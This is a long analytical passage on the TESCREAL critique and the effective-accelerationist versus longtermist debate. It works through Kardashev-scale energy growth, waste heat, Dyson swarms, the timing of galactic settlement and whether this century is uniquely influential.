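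Brennan accepts part of the case for the label. A medieval peasant who met today's Republicans and Democrats would notice that both believe in elections and free speech, and "liberal democracy" would be a useful name for what they share. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without caring for transhumanism.

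By 2026 Brennan was stressing the differences more, telling Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to be transformative in the way the internet was, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or build a Dyson sphere. This contrast is hard to reconcile with the earlier list of shared assumptions, which included a future that quickly becomes very strange. Yet in the same interview Brennan still compared the two sides to rival kinds of Lutherans.

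Brennan also attacks Torres's alternative to the techno-utopian vision. Torres has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation. Brennan replies that for most of history only half of all children lived to 15, and that 96% now do, thanks to the kind of progress Torres wants to stop. This is a serious objection to Torres's politics, but it is irrelevant to whether the seven ideologies form one movement.

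James Hughes and Eli Sennesh reply from the left. Hughes, a sociologist, has argued since the early 2000s for a democratic transhumanism, in which governments would regulate enhancement technologies and make them available to everyone. The title of their article, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", summarizes their complaint, and they criticized the acronym again on Bungacast (2025). History partly supports them. J. D. Bernal, a communist physicist, imagined space habitats and brains joined to machines in 1929, long before the libertarian Extropians did.

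A belief's origins are weak evidence about whether it is true. John Maynard Keynes was a director of the Eugenics Society from 1937 to 1944, but that is not a reason to reject his argument for government spending in a recession. Gebru and Torres would answer that in this case people inherited the prejudice along with the idea. To show that, they need evidence about people today, not only about Huxley.

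Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, told Religion News Service that the thesis is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. One such strand goes back to 1955, when John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop on machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence, two years before Huxley's essay on transhumanism. A defender of the thesis could say that most researchers had given up this general ambition by the 1990s, and that Goertzel and others revived it. Torres responded that the framework is new, that scholars are using it more often, and that there is good reason to be upset about such a powerful and dangerous movement.

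*Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on this critique to argue that the humanity AI safety promises to save leaves out Black and marginalised people, and Jacobin (2025) applies it to technology leaders who seem willing to let digital beings replace humans. But treating accelerationists and longtermists as part of one ideology can lead to mistakes. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) classes Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder as a longtermist obligation. The deaths he has in mind are from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, so his argument doesn't depend on concern for the distant future. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) is more careful, treating longtermism as something that can either justify the pursuit of AGI or supply reasons to oppose it.

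### Evidence that would settle the matter

Shared premises matter most when people's conclusions depend on them. Without the cosmic future, little would remain of the argument in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* or of Verdon's argument from thermodynamics. But the deaths of eight billion people would still be reason enough for Yudkowsky to want superintelligence banned, and Andreessen would still want growth for the sake of people alive today. The common ideology is real, but it explains much less of what the two camps want than Torres suggests.

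Membership is harder to judge, partly because Torres defines a TESCREAList as anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies. An effective altruist who reads LessWrong would qualify, so the overlap is partly a product of the definition. Asking members of each group whether they accept the other beliefs would be more informative. Existing polling suggests that their views vary. Torres calls both camps libertarian, but in a 2022 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, about three quarters of effective altruists placed themselves on the left or centre left.

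Gebru and Torres's list of wealthy supporters includes Moskovitz, Tallinn and Andreessen, but their money has gone to different ends, which suggests that they do not share one programme. Moskovitz and Tallinn have paid for much of the research on AI risk. In August 2025, Andreessen's firm helped to launch Leading the Future, a political fund with over $100 million to oppose strict rules on AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports safeguards.

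The two camps' stated policies are far apart, but the critics can point to what the companies do. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety and then joined the same race. Brennan describes parties in the Bay Area where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity to extinction. If companies that fear catastrophe keep building as fast as those that don't, Torres can reasonably say that the camps' similarities matter more than their disagreements. It would count heavily against Torres if a company that fears catastrophe accepted a binding limit and lost its place in the race as a result.

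## Whether energy use or welfare makes a future good

Bostrom and Verdon both regret that energy from suns goes unused, and would like a civilisation to use it. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* opens with suns "illuminating and heating empty rooms" while the universe's negentropy runs down. Negentropy is the opposite of entropy, and here it means roughly what Verdon means by free energy.

Bostrom disagrees with Jezos and bayeslord about what the energy is for. He regrets the waste because a civilisation could have used the energy to support "sentient beings living worthwhile lives". He leaves open what makes a life worthwhile, whether pleasure, getting what one wants, or friendship, good character and a sense of beauty. Jezos and bayeslord write of converting free energy into "utility", by which they seem to mean whatever helps a civilisation to maintain itself and grow. On that reading, growth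 is good because it leads to further growth, whether or not it improves anyone's welfare.

Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that his movement is neither left nor right but "up versus down", meaning the scale of civilisation. He described contributing to the growth of a "beautiful machine" as a higher purpose. He probably doesn't believe that growth is all that matters. *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, an account of his debate with the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy, reports that he briefly admitted to valuing things other than free energy and growth for their own sake. But a measure of progress based on energy alone could stay the same even if those other things were lost.

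### Three civilisations with the same power

Three hypothetical civilisations each capture the Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. By Bostrom's figures, a star could power computers for about 10²⁵ human-like minds. In the first civilisation, those minds are happy. In the second, the computers run software that designs, trades and builds but feels nothing. In the third, the minds are conscious and miserable, perhaps because their makers found that fear made them work harder. If each happy life counts as +1 and each miserable one as −1, the civilisations score about 10²⁵, 0 and −10²⁵, although all three use the same amount of energy.

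| Civilisation | Power (watts) | Sagan score | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy minds | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 | +10²⁵ |
| Unfeeling machines | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 | 0 |
| Miserable minds | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 | −10²⁵ |
| Humanity today, if everyone were happy | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 0.73 | +8 × 10⁹ |

On the total view, a happy humanity at today's size would be better than the unfeeling machines, which have 20 trillion times its power. A simple formula shows why:

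total welfare = P × n × w

Here P is power in watts, n is the number of minds that each watt supports, and w is the average welfare of a mind. The Kardashev scale measures only P. If n and w stay the same, doubling the power doubles total welfare, whether that total is positive or negative. Bostrom therefore has as much reason as Verdon to want a civilisation to climb the scale when w is positive, but climbing it increases suffering when w is negative.

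People can take the cosmic future seriously without looking forward to it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2021 that civilisation might gain the means to spread through the galaxy this century. In the same essay, he wrote that this expansion would not necessarily be good, especially if it prevented other forms of life from ever emerging. He found it hard to be confident either way.

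### From what nature favours to what people should want

Jezos and bayeslord derive advice from a claim about physics. They argue that the universe favours civilisations that capture more energy, so people should help civilisation capture more. The philosopher David Hume objected to this kind of step in 1740, because statements about what is the case do not, by themselves, imply anything about what ought to be. Accelerationists therefore need both sound physics and the premise that people should want whatever the universe favours.

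That premise looks bad when applied to other cases. A commenter on the notes by Jezos and bayeslord imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body should return to the ecosystem. The doctor may be right about the chemistry, but that is no reason to let her die.

Hume's point applies to Bostrom as well. Stars do burn unused, but this is a reason to act only for someone who thinks that happy lives are good and that more of them would be better. Accelerationists also need a premise about what is good, but Bostrom states his, so readers can reject it, as many people with a person-affecting view do.

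An accelerationist could say that intelligence is good in itself, and Jezos and bayeslord come close to this when they write of increasing the amount of intelligence in the universe. This view is logically consistent, but it makes energy a means to something else, as it is for Bostrom, and the three civilisations might all be equally intelligent. Someone who valued only intelligence would also have to consider a star system of tortured geniuses as good as one of happy geniuses. An accelerationist can avoid that by valuing happiness too, but then has to decide how much happiness to give up for more intelligence, and measuring energy use doesn't settle that.

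Some accelerationists reply, using the argument from selection, that resistance is futile. People can believe this prediction without welcoming it, just as patients can believe that their illness is incurable without welcoming that. If the prediction is right, nobody can influence P in the long run, but people might still influence n, the number of minds the energy supports, and w, how well their lives go.

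### Whether unfeeling machines would lose out

Jezos and bayeslord think that the second civilisation would never get that far. They tell readers not to worry about "zombies", a philosophers' term for beings that act as if they were conscious but feel nothing. They claim that such minds would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones. That they address this worry suggests that they, too, would see something missing from a universe of unfeeling machines.

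The claim is weak, because natural selection acts on what things do. If two machines behave identically and only one of them feels anything, they will capture the same energy and make the same number of copies. Consciousness may change behaviour, for instance by combining information from many senses for a single decision. Even then, the unfeeling machine will lose only if no unconscious mechanism can do that job with as few resources. Chess programs overtook the best human players decades ago, and hardly anyone thinks the programs feel anything.

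If feeling takes extra computation, selection would favour machines that don't feel. Bostrom described such a future in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. Digital minds under competitive pressure might hand more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, leaving a rich and complex economy with nobody in it whose welfare mattered.

The best evidence for Jezos and bayeslord's view is that consciousness evolved, which suggests that it is useful to animals, or at least comes with something useful. But evolution could only modify existing brains, whereas engineers can start from scratch. Jezos and bayeslord also suppose that consciousness appears at a certain scale of intelligence, in a phase transition like water freezing. If so, highly intelligent zombies would be impossible, not just disadvantaged, and the evolutionary argument would be unnecessary. They give no evidence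 for such a threshold, and researchers have not agreed on a test for consciousness that could detect one.

Even if they are right, their argument rules out only the unfeeling machines, because the miserable minds are conscious. Pain probably evolved because animals that felt it avoided injury, so selection may well favour minds that suffer a good deal.

### What more energy has done for people

An accelerationist can instead argue that growth has made people's lives better and is therefore a sensible aim. Energy use is then a proxy for welfare. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)?* wrote that proxies go wrong when people forget they are proxies, keep pursuing them after they diverge from the original goal, and finally abandon that goal. The commenter suspected that a hard-core accelerationist would claim the reverse, that entropy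 was always the true goal and humans strayed from it when they came to want love and friendship.

Few people would go that far. For everyone else, whether using more energy makes a future better depends largely on how long welfare keeps rising with it. Among poor countries, the rise is steep. *Max Power*, a paper on the fair distribution of energy, compares energy use with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy on a scale from 0 to 1. The index climbs from around 0.3 to 0.8 as energy use goes from almost nothing to 100 gigajoules (GJ) per person per year, but it is only about 0.9 at 300 GJ.

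In a broader comparison, most gains end sooner. Rob Jackson, an Earth scientist at Stanford, and colleagues studied nine measures of wellbeing in 140 countries from 1971 to 2018. Most improved steeply with energy use before levelling off, according to Stanford News' *Stanford study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health* (2022). Visualizing Energy's *Does more energy use lead to greater life satisfaction?* reports a similar pattern when people rate their own lives from 0 to 10.

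| Measure | Where the gains flatten (GJ per person per year) |
|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | rapid gains end at 20–40 |
| Most of the Stanford measures, including life expectancy and infant mortality | 10–75 |
| Human Development Index | 100–110 |
| Air quality | about 125 |

In 2018, average energy use per person was 79 GJ worldwide and 284 GJ in the United States. Jackson and colleagues concluded that an equal share of today's energy could, in principle, bring everyone close to the best health and happiness that any country now has. The countries whose people rate their lives above 7 use from 47 GJ per person, in Costa Rica, to 672 GJ, in Iceland.

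These comparisons do not show that energy causes the gains. Weitensfelder, Moshammer and Ataniyazova (2024), in *Energy Consumption, Energy Distribution, and Clean Energy Use Together Affect Life Expectancy*, found that energy use and income rise together too closely for them to separate the two effects. For each year from 1972 to 2014, they fitted the equation

life expectancy = a + b × min(E, c)

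where E is energy use per person and c is the threshold above which more energy adds nothing. They found a clear threshold every year, although it shifted, and it rose after 2000. But the equation makes the line completely flat above c, so it could not have picked up a small continuing gain.

Changes within countries show much the same pattern. *Energy Sustainability with a Focus on Environmental Perspectives* reports that income per person in the rich G7 economies roughly doubled between 1973 and 2015, while energy use per person hardly changed. Energy use stayed flat partly because factories moved abroad. In *Is global human well-being peaking?*, Grafton, Chu and colleagues found that people usually live longer as their country's income rises, though the gain shrinks as the country gets richer. They found no overall link between rising income and life satisfaction.

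Growth has probably done a great deal for welfare, and it could do more for the 1.2 billion people who, according to Stanford News, live without electricity. The case for giving Americans more energy is much weaker. Neither finding is much use for judging the Kardashev scale, because the amounts of energy on it are so much larger. If today's population shared the 10¹⁶ watts of Sagan's Type I, each person would have about 38,000 GJ a year, about 135 times the American average.

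Bostrom noted this problem in 2003, observing that Bill Gates does not seem to have dramatically higher wellbeing than many people with far less money. But he thought future technology might provide new ways to turn resources into welfare, by lengthening lives and expanding minds, and that these gains need not diminish.

The extra energy could also support more people instead of richer ones. At today's average of 79 GJ per person, a Type I civilization would have enough for about 4 trillion people. The flattening in the data is per person, so it doesn't give someone with the total view a reason to stop growth. The flattening matters much more to someone who cares only about people who will exist anyway.

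### Barrow's inward scale

A civilisation can also support more minds by using each watt more efficiently. In 1998, the British cosmologist John Barrow proposed a scale that ranks civilisations by the size of the smallest objects they can control. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), by the philosopher Clément Vidal, gives the approximate size of those objects at each level.

| Barrow type | What the civilisation can control | Length (metres) |
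|---|---|---|
| I-minus | Objects of its own size | 1 |
| II-minus | Genes | 10⁻⁷ |
| III-minus | Molecules | 10⁻⁹ |
| IV-minus | Atoms | 10⁻¹¹ |
| V-minus | Atomic nuclei | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| VI-minus | Elementary particles | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Omega-minus | The structure of space and time | 10⁻³⁵ |

Barrow thought humanity had only just begun to control atoms. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) places humanity as high as VI-minus, because physicists can now set the spin of a single electron.

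Barrow focused on the control of small things because rearranging large ones takes enormous energy, and people had found it more economical to work at small scales. Computing supports his argument. Gurses calculates that the energy needed for one logic operation has fallen about 500 billion-fold since 1950, partly through miniaturisation. Humanity's total power use has risen less than fivefold since Kardashev's 1964 paper. But *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) points out that particle accelerators use a lot of energy to break up very small things, so a civilisation may advance on both Barrow's scale and Kardashev's at once.

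Ćirković takes an extreme case from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which uploaded minds live in computers so small and efficient that astronomers might detect no waste heat from them. Such a civilisation could be happier than a Type II civilisation and still score very low on Kardashev's scale. It could also be miserable, because welfare depends on neither miniaturisation nor power.

Efficiency has limits too. By Gurses's figures, today's chips use about 60 million times the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit at the temperature of deep space. Better hardware could therefore multiply n by at most 60 million for digital minds that run on bit-erasing computers. Capturing the Sun's whole output would multiply P by 20 trillion. Someone who wants as many happy minds as possible would improve efficiency first, but would eventually want to capture the Sun's output as well.

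## How fast energy use could grow and what delay would cost

At a steady rate of growth, humanity would reach the Sun's whole output, 20 trillion times its present power use, sooner than that number suggests. If power grows by a fraction g each year, it rises from P₀ to P₁ in

t = ln(P₁ / P₀) / ln(1 + g)

years, and the natural logarithm of 20 trillion is only about 31.

| Growth per year | Years to Sagan's Type I | Years to Type II |
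|---|---|---|
| 1% | 630 | 3,100 |
| 2% | 320 | 1,550 |
| 3% | 210 | 1,040 |
| 9% | 73 | 360 |
| 30% | 24 | 120 |
| 50% | 15 | 76 |

Energy use would have to grow by roughly 9% a year to reach Type I by 2100, and by roughly 50% a year to reach Type II by then.

Past growth has been much slower. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) put world energy use at about 6,000 terawatt-hours in 1800 and 180,000 in 2022. That thirtyfold rise averages 1.5% a year, the same rate as in Han and colleagues' curve. Kardashev assumed only 1%, at which energy use would take 3,200 years to reach the Sun's output. In 1975 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner projected 7%, in line with the data of the time, but growth has since slowed to around 2% (Haqq-Misra et al., 2025).

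Data centres' energy use is growing faster. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) cites a projection that their electricity use will rise from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030, or about 15% a year. But in 2024 they accounted for only 0.24% of the world's energy use. Even if they kept up that pace, they would not use as much energy as the whole world does now until about 2068. Reaching Type II this century would therefore require a break from past growth rates, most plausibly through machines that build more machines.

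### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people use on Earth ends up as heat. At present this adds only 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from greenhouse gases, but it grows along with energy use. Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming by balancing the heat that reaches the Earth's surface against the heat that leaves it. With their figures for the Earth, the equation becomes

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q / 238)^¼ − 1]

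where Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre, 238 is the sunlight the Earth absorbs in the same units, and 288 is the average surface temperature in kelvins. Sagan's Type I would release about 20 watts per square metre and warm the Earth by nearly 6°C, on top of any greenhouse warming. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which a rapid rise of that size is enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. At 2% growth, it is about 320 years away. A rise of 42°C, which could cost the planet much of its water, would follow about a century later.

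Andreessen's thousandfold increase in energy use would warm the Earth by about 11°C if the energy came from nuclear power. Solar panels add heat only because they are darker than what they cover. Most of the sunlight that hits them would have warmed the ground anyway, so solar power causes at least 70% less warming than nuclear for the same amount of power. But even perfect panels over the entire planet would bring humanity only to 1.12 on Sagan's scale.

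Balbi and Lingam also calculate that a civilisation confined to an Earth-like planet can't get beyond about 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale without making the planet uninhabitable. That limit is hard to reconcile with their own equation, which gives less than 1°C of warming at that level, and may come from an error in the units. Even if the limit is wrong, a few more centuries of growth at the historical rate would make the Earth unpleasant or worse, unless most of the energy use moved off the planet. Computers in orbit, like those SpaceX plans, would shed their heat into space.

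### Limits from starlight and mass

Haqq-Misra and colleagues suggest treating the Kardashev scale as a "luminosity limit", the most starlight that a civilisation could collect within a region of a given size. Type II would then be the upper limit for a single star, without implying that any civilisation will reach it. No real civilisation could quite reach it, because every machine wastes some of the energy it takes in.

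Their ten scenarios for a thousand years from now all stay well below the ceiling. Humanity uses about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year now, and only one scenario, "Deus Ex Machina", passes Type I, at 10²⁵ joules a year. Reaching that level would take average growth of just under 1% a year, almost exactly the rate Kardashev assumed. In the next highest scenario, energy use is about 33 times today's, and in two it is lower than today's. In "Out of Eden", people can draw on resources as far out as the edge of the solar system while using only about three times today's energy. So spreading through space doesn't have to mean using vastly more power, although people who use the scale often assume that it does.

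A civilisation could in principle exceed the limit set by starlight, because a star turns only a tiny part of its mass into light. Converting all of the Sun's mass into energy over 10 billion years would supply about 1,500 times the Sun's present output. Haqq-Misra and colleagues speculate about "stellivores", civilisations that feed on the matter of stars, and suggest looking for them among known pairs of stars in which one draws matter from the other. So far there is no evidence that any of these pairs is alive or artificial.

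### The Cognitive Kardashev Scale

Sharma asks how much computing each level of the scale could support. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

operations per second = f × P × η

Here f is the share of power that goes to computing, P is total power in watts, and η is the number of operations per joule. Sharma takes 10¹² operations per joule as a realistic figure for AI hardware in 2026, and 10¹⁶ operations per second as the equivalent of a human brain. If all the power went to computing, the results would be as follows.

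| Level | Operations per second | Brain-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity today | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 billion |
| Type I | 10²⁸ | 1 trillion |
| Type II | 3.8 × 10³⁸ | 3.8 × 10²² |
| Type III | 4 × 10⁴⁹ | 4 × 10³³ |

The brain figure could be ten times too high or too low. Sharma uses it for comparison and does not claim that this many operations would produce a mind.

AI computing in 2024 was between 200,000 and a million brain-equivalents, thousands of times less than today's energy supply could support. This gap weakens the near-term case for climbing the Kardashev scale. If hardware became 100 times as efficient, 5% of the energy people already use would support one brain-equivalent for each of 10 billion people. Sharma stresses that whether everyone would get one is a political question.

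The same numbers make Bostrom's estimate of the minds a star could support look less extravagant. He assumed 10⁴² operations a second, which would require about 2,600 times as many operations per joule as Sharma's figure for current hardware. By Sharma's estimates, the human brain may already be that efficient.

### Six hours of sunlight

Energy use could grow much faster than anything in the first table if machines could copy themselves. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilisation might take Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm. The scenario starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet, which turn a third of the sunlight into usable power. A tenth of that power goes into throwing rock into space. Half of the rock can become solar collectors, which take five years to make and put into orbit.

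On those assumptions, the first square kilometre of collectors would supply enough energy in five years to lift the material for about 670 more. Those would power further lifting in turn, and Mercury would be gone in 31 years. The collecting area would more than triple every year, on average over the whole period.

The exact figures matter much less than whether the loop works at all, and nobody has built a factory that can copy itself from raw rock. Keeping the collectors from colliding may also be harder than Armstrong and Sandberg suggest. They think careful coordination and minor course corrections would be enough. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) points out that catching light in every direction requires orbits at many different angles. Only a limited number of belts fit without crossing, and collectors on crossing paths could collide at speeds comparable to their orbital speed.

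Once a swarm is in place, Armstrong and Sandberg propose launching probes directly at every galaxy within reach, using electromagnetic guns so that the probes need fuel only for braking. Each probe would carry a machine that could copy itself on arrival, build another swarm and settle the rest of the galaxy. They assume this machine would weigh 30 grams, partly because an acorn can weigh one gram and still grow into an oak tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is a 500-tonne design from 1980.

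| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30 g machine | Launch time, 500 t machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The launch times hold only if the swarm's entire output goes into the launch. Launching the heavier machine would take 11,400 years instead of the six hours in the paper's title, but that is still very short on a cosmic scale, so the argument survives. Braking is a more serious weakness. The fission probe sets out at 35 tonnes and burns or discards all but 30 grams to slow down, and Armstrong and Sandberg admit that this may be their least cautious assumption. The probes would also have to work after millions or billions of years in space.

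If they are even roughly right, a civilisation could go from its first factory on Mercury to settling billions of galaxies without ever controlling a whole galaxy's power. This is the best physical argument for speed, because how soon settlers could leave would depend on when people build the first self-copying factory, and the galaxies are moving away in the meantime.

### Three galaxies a year

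The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so there is a distance beyond which nothing that leaves now can ever arrive, even at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts it at 16.5 billion light years and estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within it. (Armstrong and Sandberg's totals are lower partly because they count only bright galaxies.) Measured against the galaxies, that radius shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about

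3 × 1 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to an annual loss of one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years 2%, and a billion years about 20%. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would still be reachable.

Losing three galaxies a year is enormous in absolute terms, but a year's delay would be worth it if it raised the chance of success by more than one in 5 billion. Ord therefore rejects a "grand strategy of haste" in *The Precipice*. At this rate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 50 million years, five times Bostrom's figure.

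Better ships would also be worth waiting for. The number of galaxies within reach rises with the cube of a ship's speed, so ships that were 1% faster could reach about 3% more galaxies, enough to make up for a delay of about 150 million years. A civilisation wouldn't need the Dyson swarm to launch them. If it stayed at Sagan's Type I and put all its power into the fission launch, it would need about 700,000 years to save up the energy and would lose the chance to reach about 0.014% of the galaxies in that time.

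The starlight lost in the meantime adds little to this, since a star like the Sun gives off only about one part in 10 billion of its total light each year, and the smallest stars last for trillions of years. Ord also notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Dropping matter into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. If a civilisation learned to do that, the light stars will ever give off would equal less than 2% of the energy it could get from their mass.

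Some of that energy might be more useful later. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and space is cooling as it expands. By Ord's figures, the same energy could erase a trillion times as many bits 500 billion years from now. Some physicists have questioned the strategy of waiting, and computers may not work in such cold. But if the strategy is sound, a civilisation should claim its galaxies early and then use their energy very slowly, which is close to the opposite of maximising power.

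These figures depend on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, staying constant. If it weakened enough, there would be no final limit on how many galaxies a civilisation could reach, and even less reason to hurry. If it strengthened, the expansion could eventually tear everything apart, and a civilisation might have much less time.

### Rival civilisations

Humanity would lose more by delaying if it had to compete with aliens. Suppose rivals a billion light years away in every direction set out at the same time as humanity, and both sides travel at almost the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, they would meet halfway, and each year that humanity waited would move the meeting point half a light year closer to Earth. Humanity's share would shrink by about one part in 330 million a year. That is 15 times Ord's rate, but a one-percentage-point cut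 in existential risk would still justify a delay of about 3 million years.

A few years' delay would matter only if rival civilisations were close. If they were 1,000 light years away, each year of delay would reduce humanity's share by 0.3%, and a ten-year pause would need to reduce risk by about three percentage points to make up for the loss. But rivals that close would have arrived already unless they had reached humanity's stage within about a thousand years of us, which would be a remarkable coincidence in a galaxy some 10 billion years old.

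We see no sign of other civilisations, which suggests that rivals are rare. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that civilisations in about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached the Milky Way by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. Perhaps intelligent life seldom evolves, or destroys itself before it can spread. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) offers another explanation, that no civilisation can sustain exponential growth. If so, the growth accelerationists want could not last, and there would be no rivals to race.

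However, fast-moving rivals would be hard to see coming. Ord shows that a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light would already be halfway here when its light first arrived, and one spreading at nearly the speed of light would give almost no warning. If rivals were already that close, hurrying now would do little to help humanity.

A galaxy that aliens settle first isn't necessarily wasted. On the total view, happy lives count equally whether or not they descend from humans. If the aliens would live well, their presence makes both delay and human extinction less bad, because they would fill much of the space that humans didn't. If they would fill it with suffering, or with machines that feel nothing, it matters more that humans survive and get there first.

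## Whether this century decides the cosmic future

A few years' delay shrinks the reachable universe very little, so decisions about AI matter to the cosmic future only if they change the chance of reaching it or what it will be like. Someone can expect civilisation to fill the galaxy one day and still think this century matters no more to the outcome than any of the next thousand. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) pointed out that longtermism does not imply that we live at the most influential time, yet longtermists tended to believe both. He had the impression that many of them thought the second claim was more than 30% likely to be true.

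### Karnofsky's most important century

Karnofsky made the case for a decisive century in 2021 in *The "most important century" blog post series* on his blog, Cold Takes. He argues that AI may learn to do the work of scientists and engineers, that a productivity explosion may follow, and that the new technology could support a stable civilisation spread across the galaxy. Whoever is in control when the expansion starts might shape it for billions of years. He thinks the result could be a utopia, a dystopia or anything in between.

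The explosion depends on a feedback loop between resources and ideas. In Karnofsky's illustration, a society starts with eight units of food and eight ideas, each of which raises the harvest by half. Its food supply grows to

8 × 1.5⁸ ≈ 205

units, enough to feed 205 people, who go on to have 205 ideas. He thinks economies worked roughly like this for most of history. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI that could do research would restore it, because anyone with more money could run more copies.

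Research also needs experiments, many of them slow. MacAskill, who now expects an explosion of this kind, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours in 2025 that an ideal trial of how diet affects lifespan would take 70 years. New drugs would still need human trials, so medicine would probably speed up less than mathematics. These delays make a sudden leap in every field unlikely, but Karnofsky allows most of a century for the advances.

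In 2021 he thought AI that could automate research was more likely than not to arrive by 2100. He relied partly on his colleagues' estimates of when developers could afford to train a model that does as much computing as a human brain. At the time, no model did even 1% as much.

### Why Karnofsky calls every view "wild"

Karnofsky says he doubted for years that this century would settle the fate of the galaxy, because living in such a century would be a remarkable coincidence. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he answers that the alternatives are strange too. Even if civilisations keep collapsing and expansion through the galaxy begins only in 100,000 years, that delay is less than a hundred-thousandth of the age of the universe. People alive today would still be among the first of a vast number, and they would live beside the one star whose inhabitants went on to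 fill the galaxy.

A sceptic can say that the expansion will never happen, because it may be impossible, people may not want it, or humanity may die out without leaving behind machines that could do it. Karnofsky puts the chance that some such obstacle will prevent it at more than 50%, but thinks nobody could reasonably put it close to 100%. He suspects the galaxy looks empty because intelligent life is extremely rare. Signs of life elsewhere would make him much more doubtful about expansion, since whatever had stopped the others would probably stop humanity too.

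This answers anyone who rejects Karnofsky's view merely because it makes our era special, but it does much less to single out this century. If expansion begins in 100,000 years, people in each of the thousand centuries before then will be able to say that they live remarkably early. Karnofsky accepts that this slower timetable would make the matter less urgent for people now. His case for this century in particular therefore depends on the forecasts about AI.

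### Long odds against any one century

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues that we probably aren't. He takes the phrase "hinge of history" from Derek Parfit and measures a time's influence by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a given sum then. This matters to donors because money that earns 5% a year above inflation grows 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a patient longtermist should save unless the present offers unusually good opportunities.

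His first argument concerns the odds before anyone looks at the evidence. If n people are still to live, and we know nothing about our place among them, the chance of being one of the m most influential is m/n. Settling just 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way could mean a trillion trillion future people. The chance of being among the million most influential is then

10⁶ / 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸

or about the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in 100 million. To raise that to one in ten, the evidence would have to favour the claim by a factor of about 10 million. MacAskill notes that a medical trial with a barely significant result favours its conclusion by a factor of about three, and that the arguments for a decisive century were informal.

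MacAskill also distrusts people's judgement of their own times. In the third century BC the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural. That European would have done more good by leaving money to us than by trying to improve the distant future directly. MacAskill expects later generations to have a similar advantage over us.

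MacAskill thinks there are two good replies. The first is that humanity still lives on one planet, where a small group can affect everyone. The second is that the economy is growing unusually fast, and rapid technological change makes it likelier that people will soon invent whatever settles the future. Such growth can't last, since after 10,000 years at 2% a year, the economy would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Someone who sees even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth should therefore see at least a 10% chance that it falls in the 10,000 years around now.

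Spreading a 10% chance evenly over those 100 centuries gives this century a 0.1% chance of being the most influential. If a civilisation lasted a billion years, an even spread over all 10 million centuries would give this one a chance of only one in 10 million, so considering growth alone raises its odds 10,000-fold. MacAskill concluded that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but he saw no strong reason to think they are alive today.

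MacAskill's starting odds also matter less than they seem to, because they treat us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If 10²⁴ are still to come, a random person has a one in 10 trillion chance of being born this early, yet we would plainly be among those early people. Observation can overcome very long odds, and if early people tend to have more influence, observing that we are early has already overcome much of the long odds MacAskill starts with.

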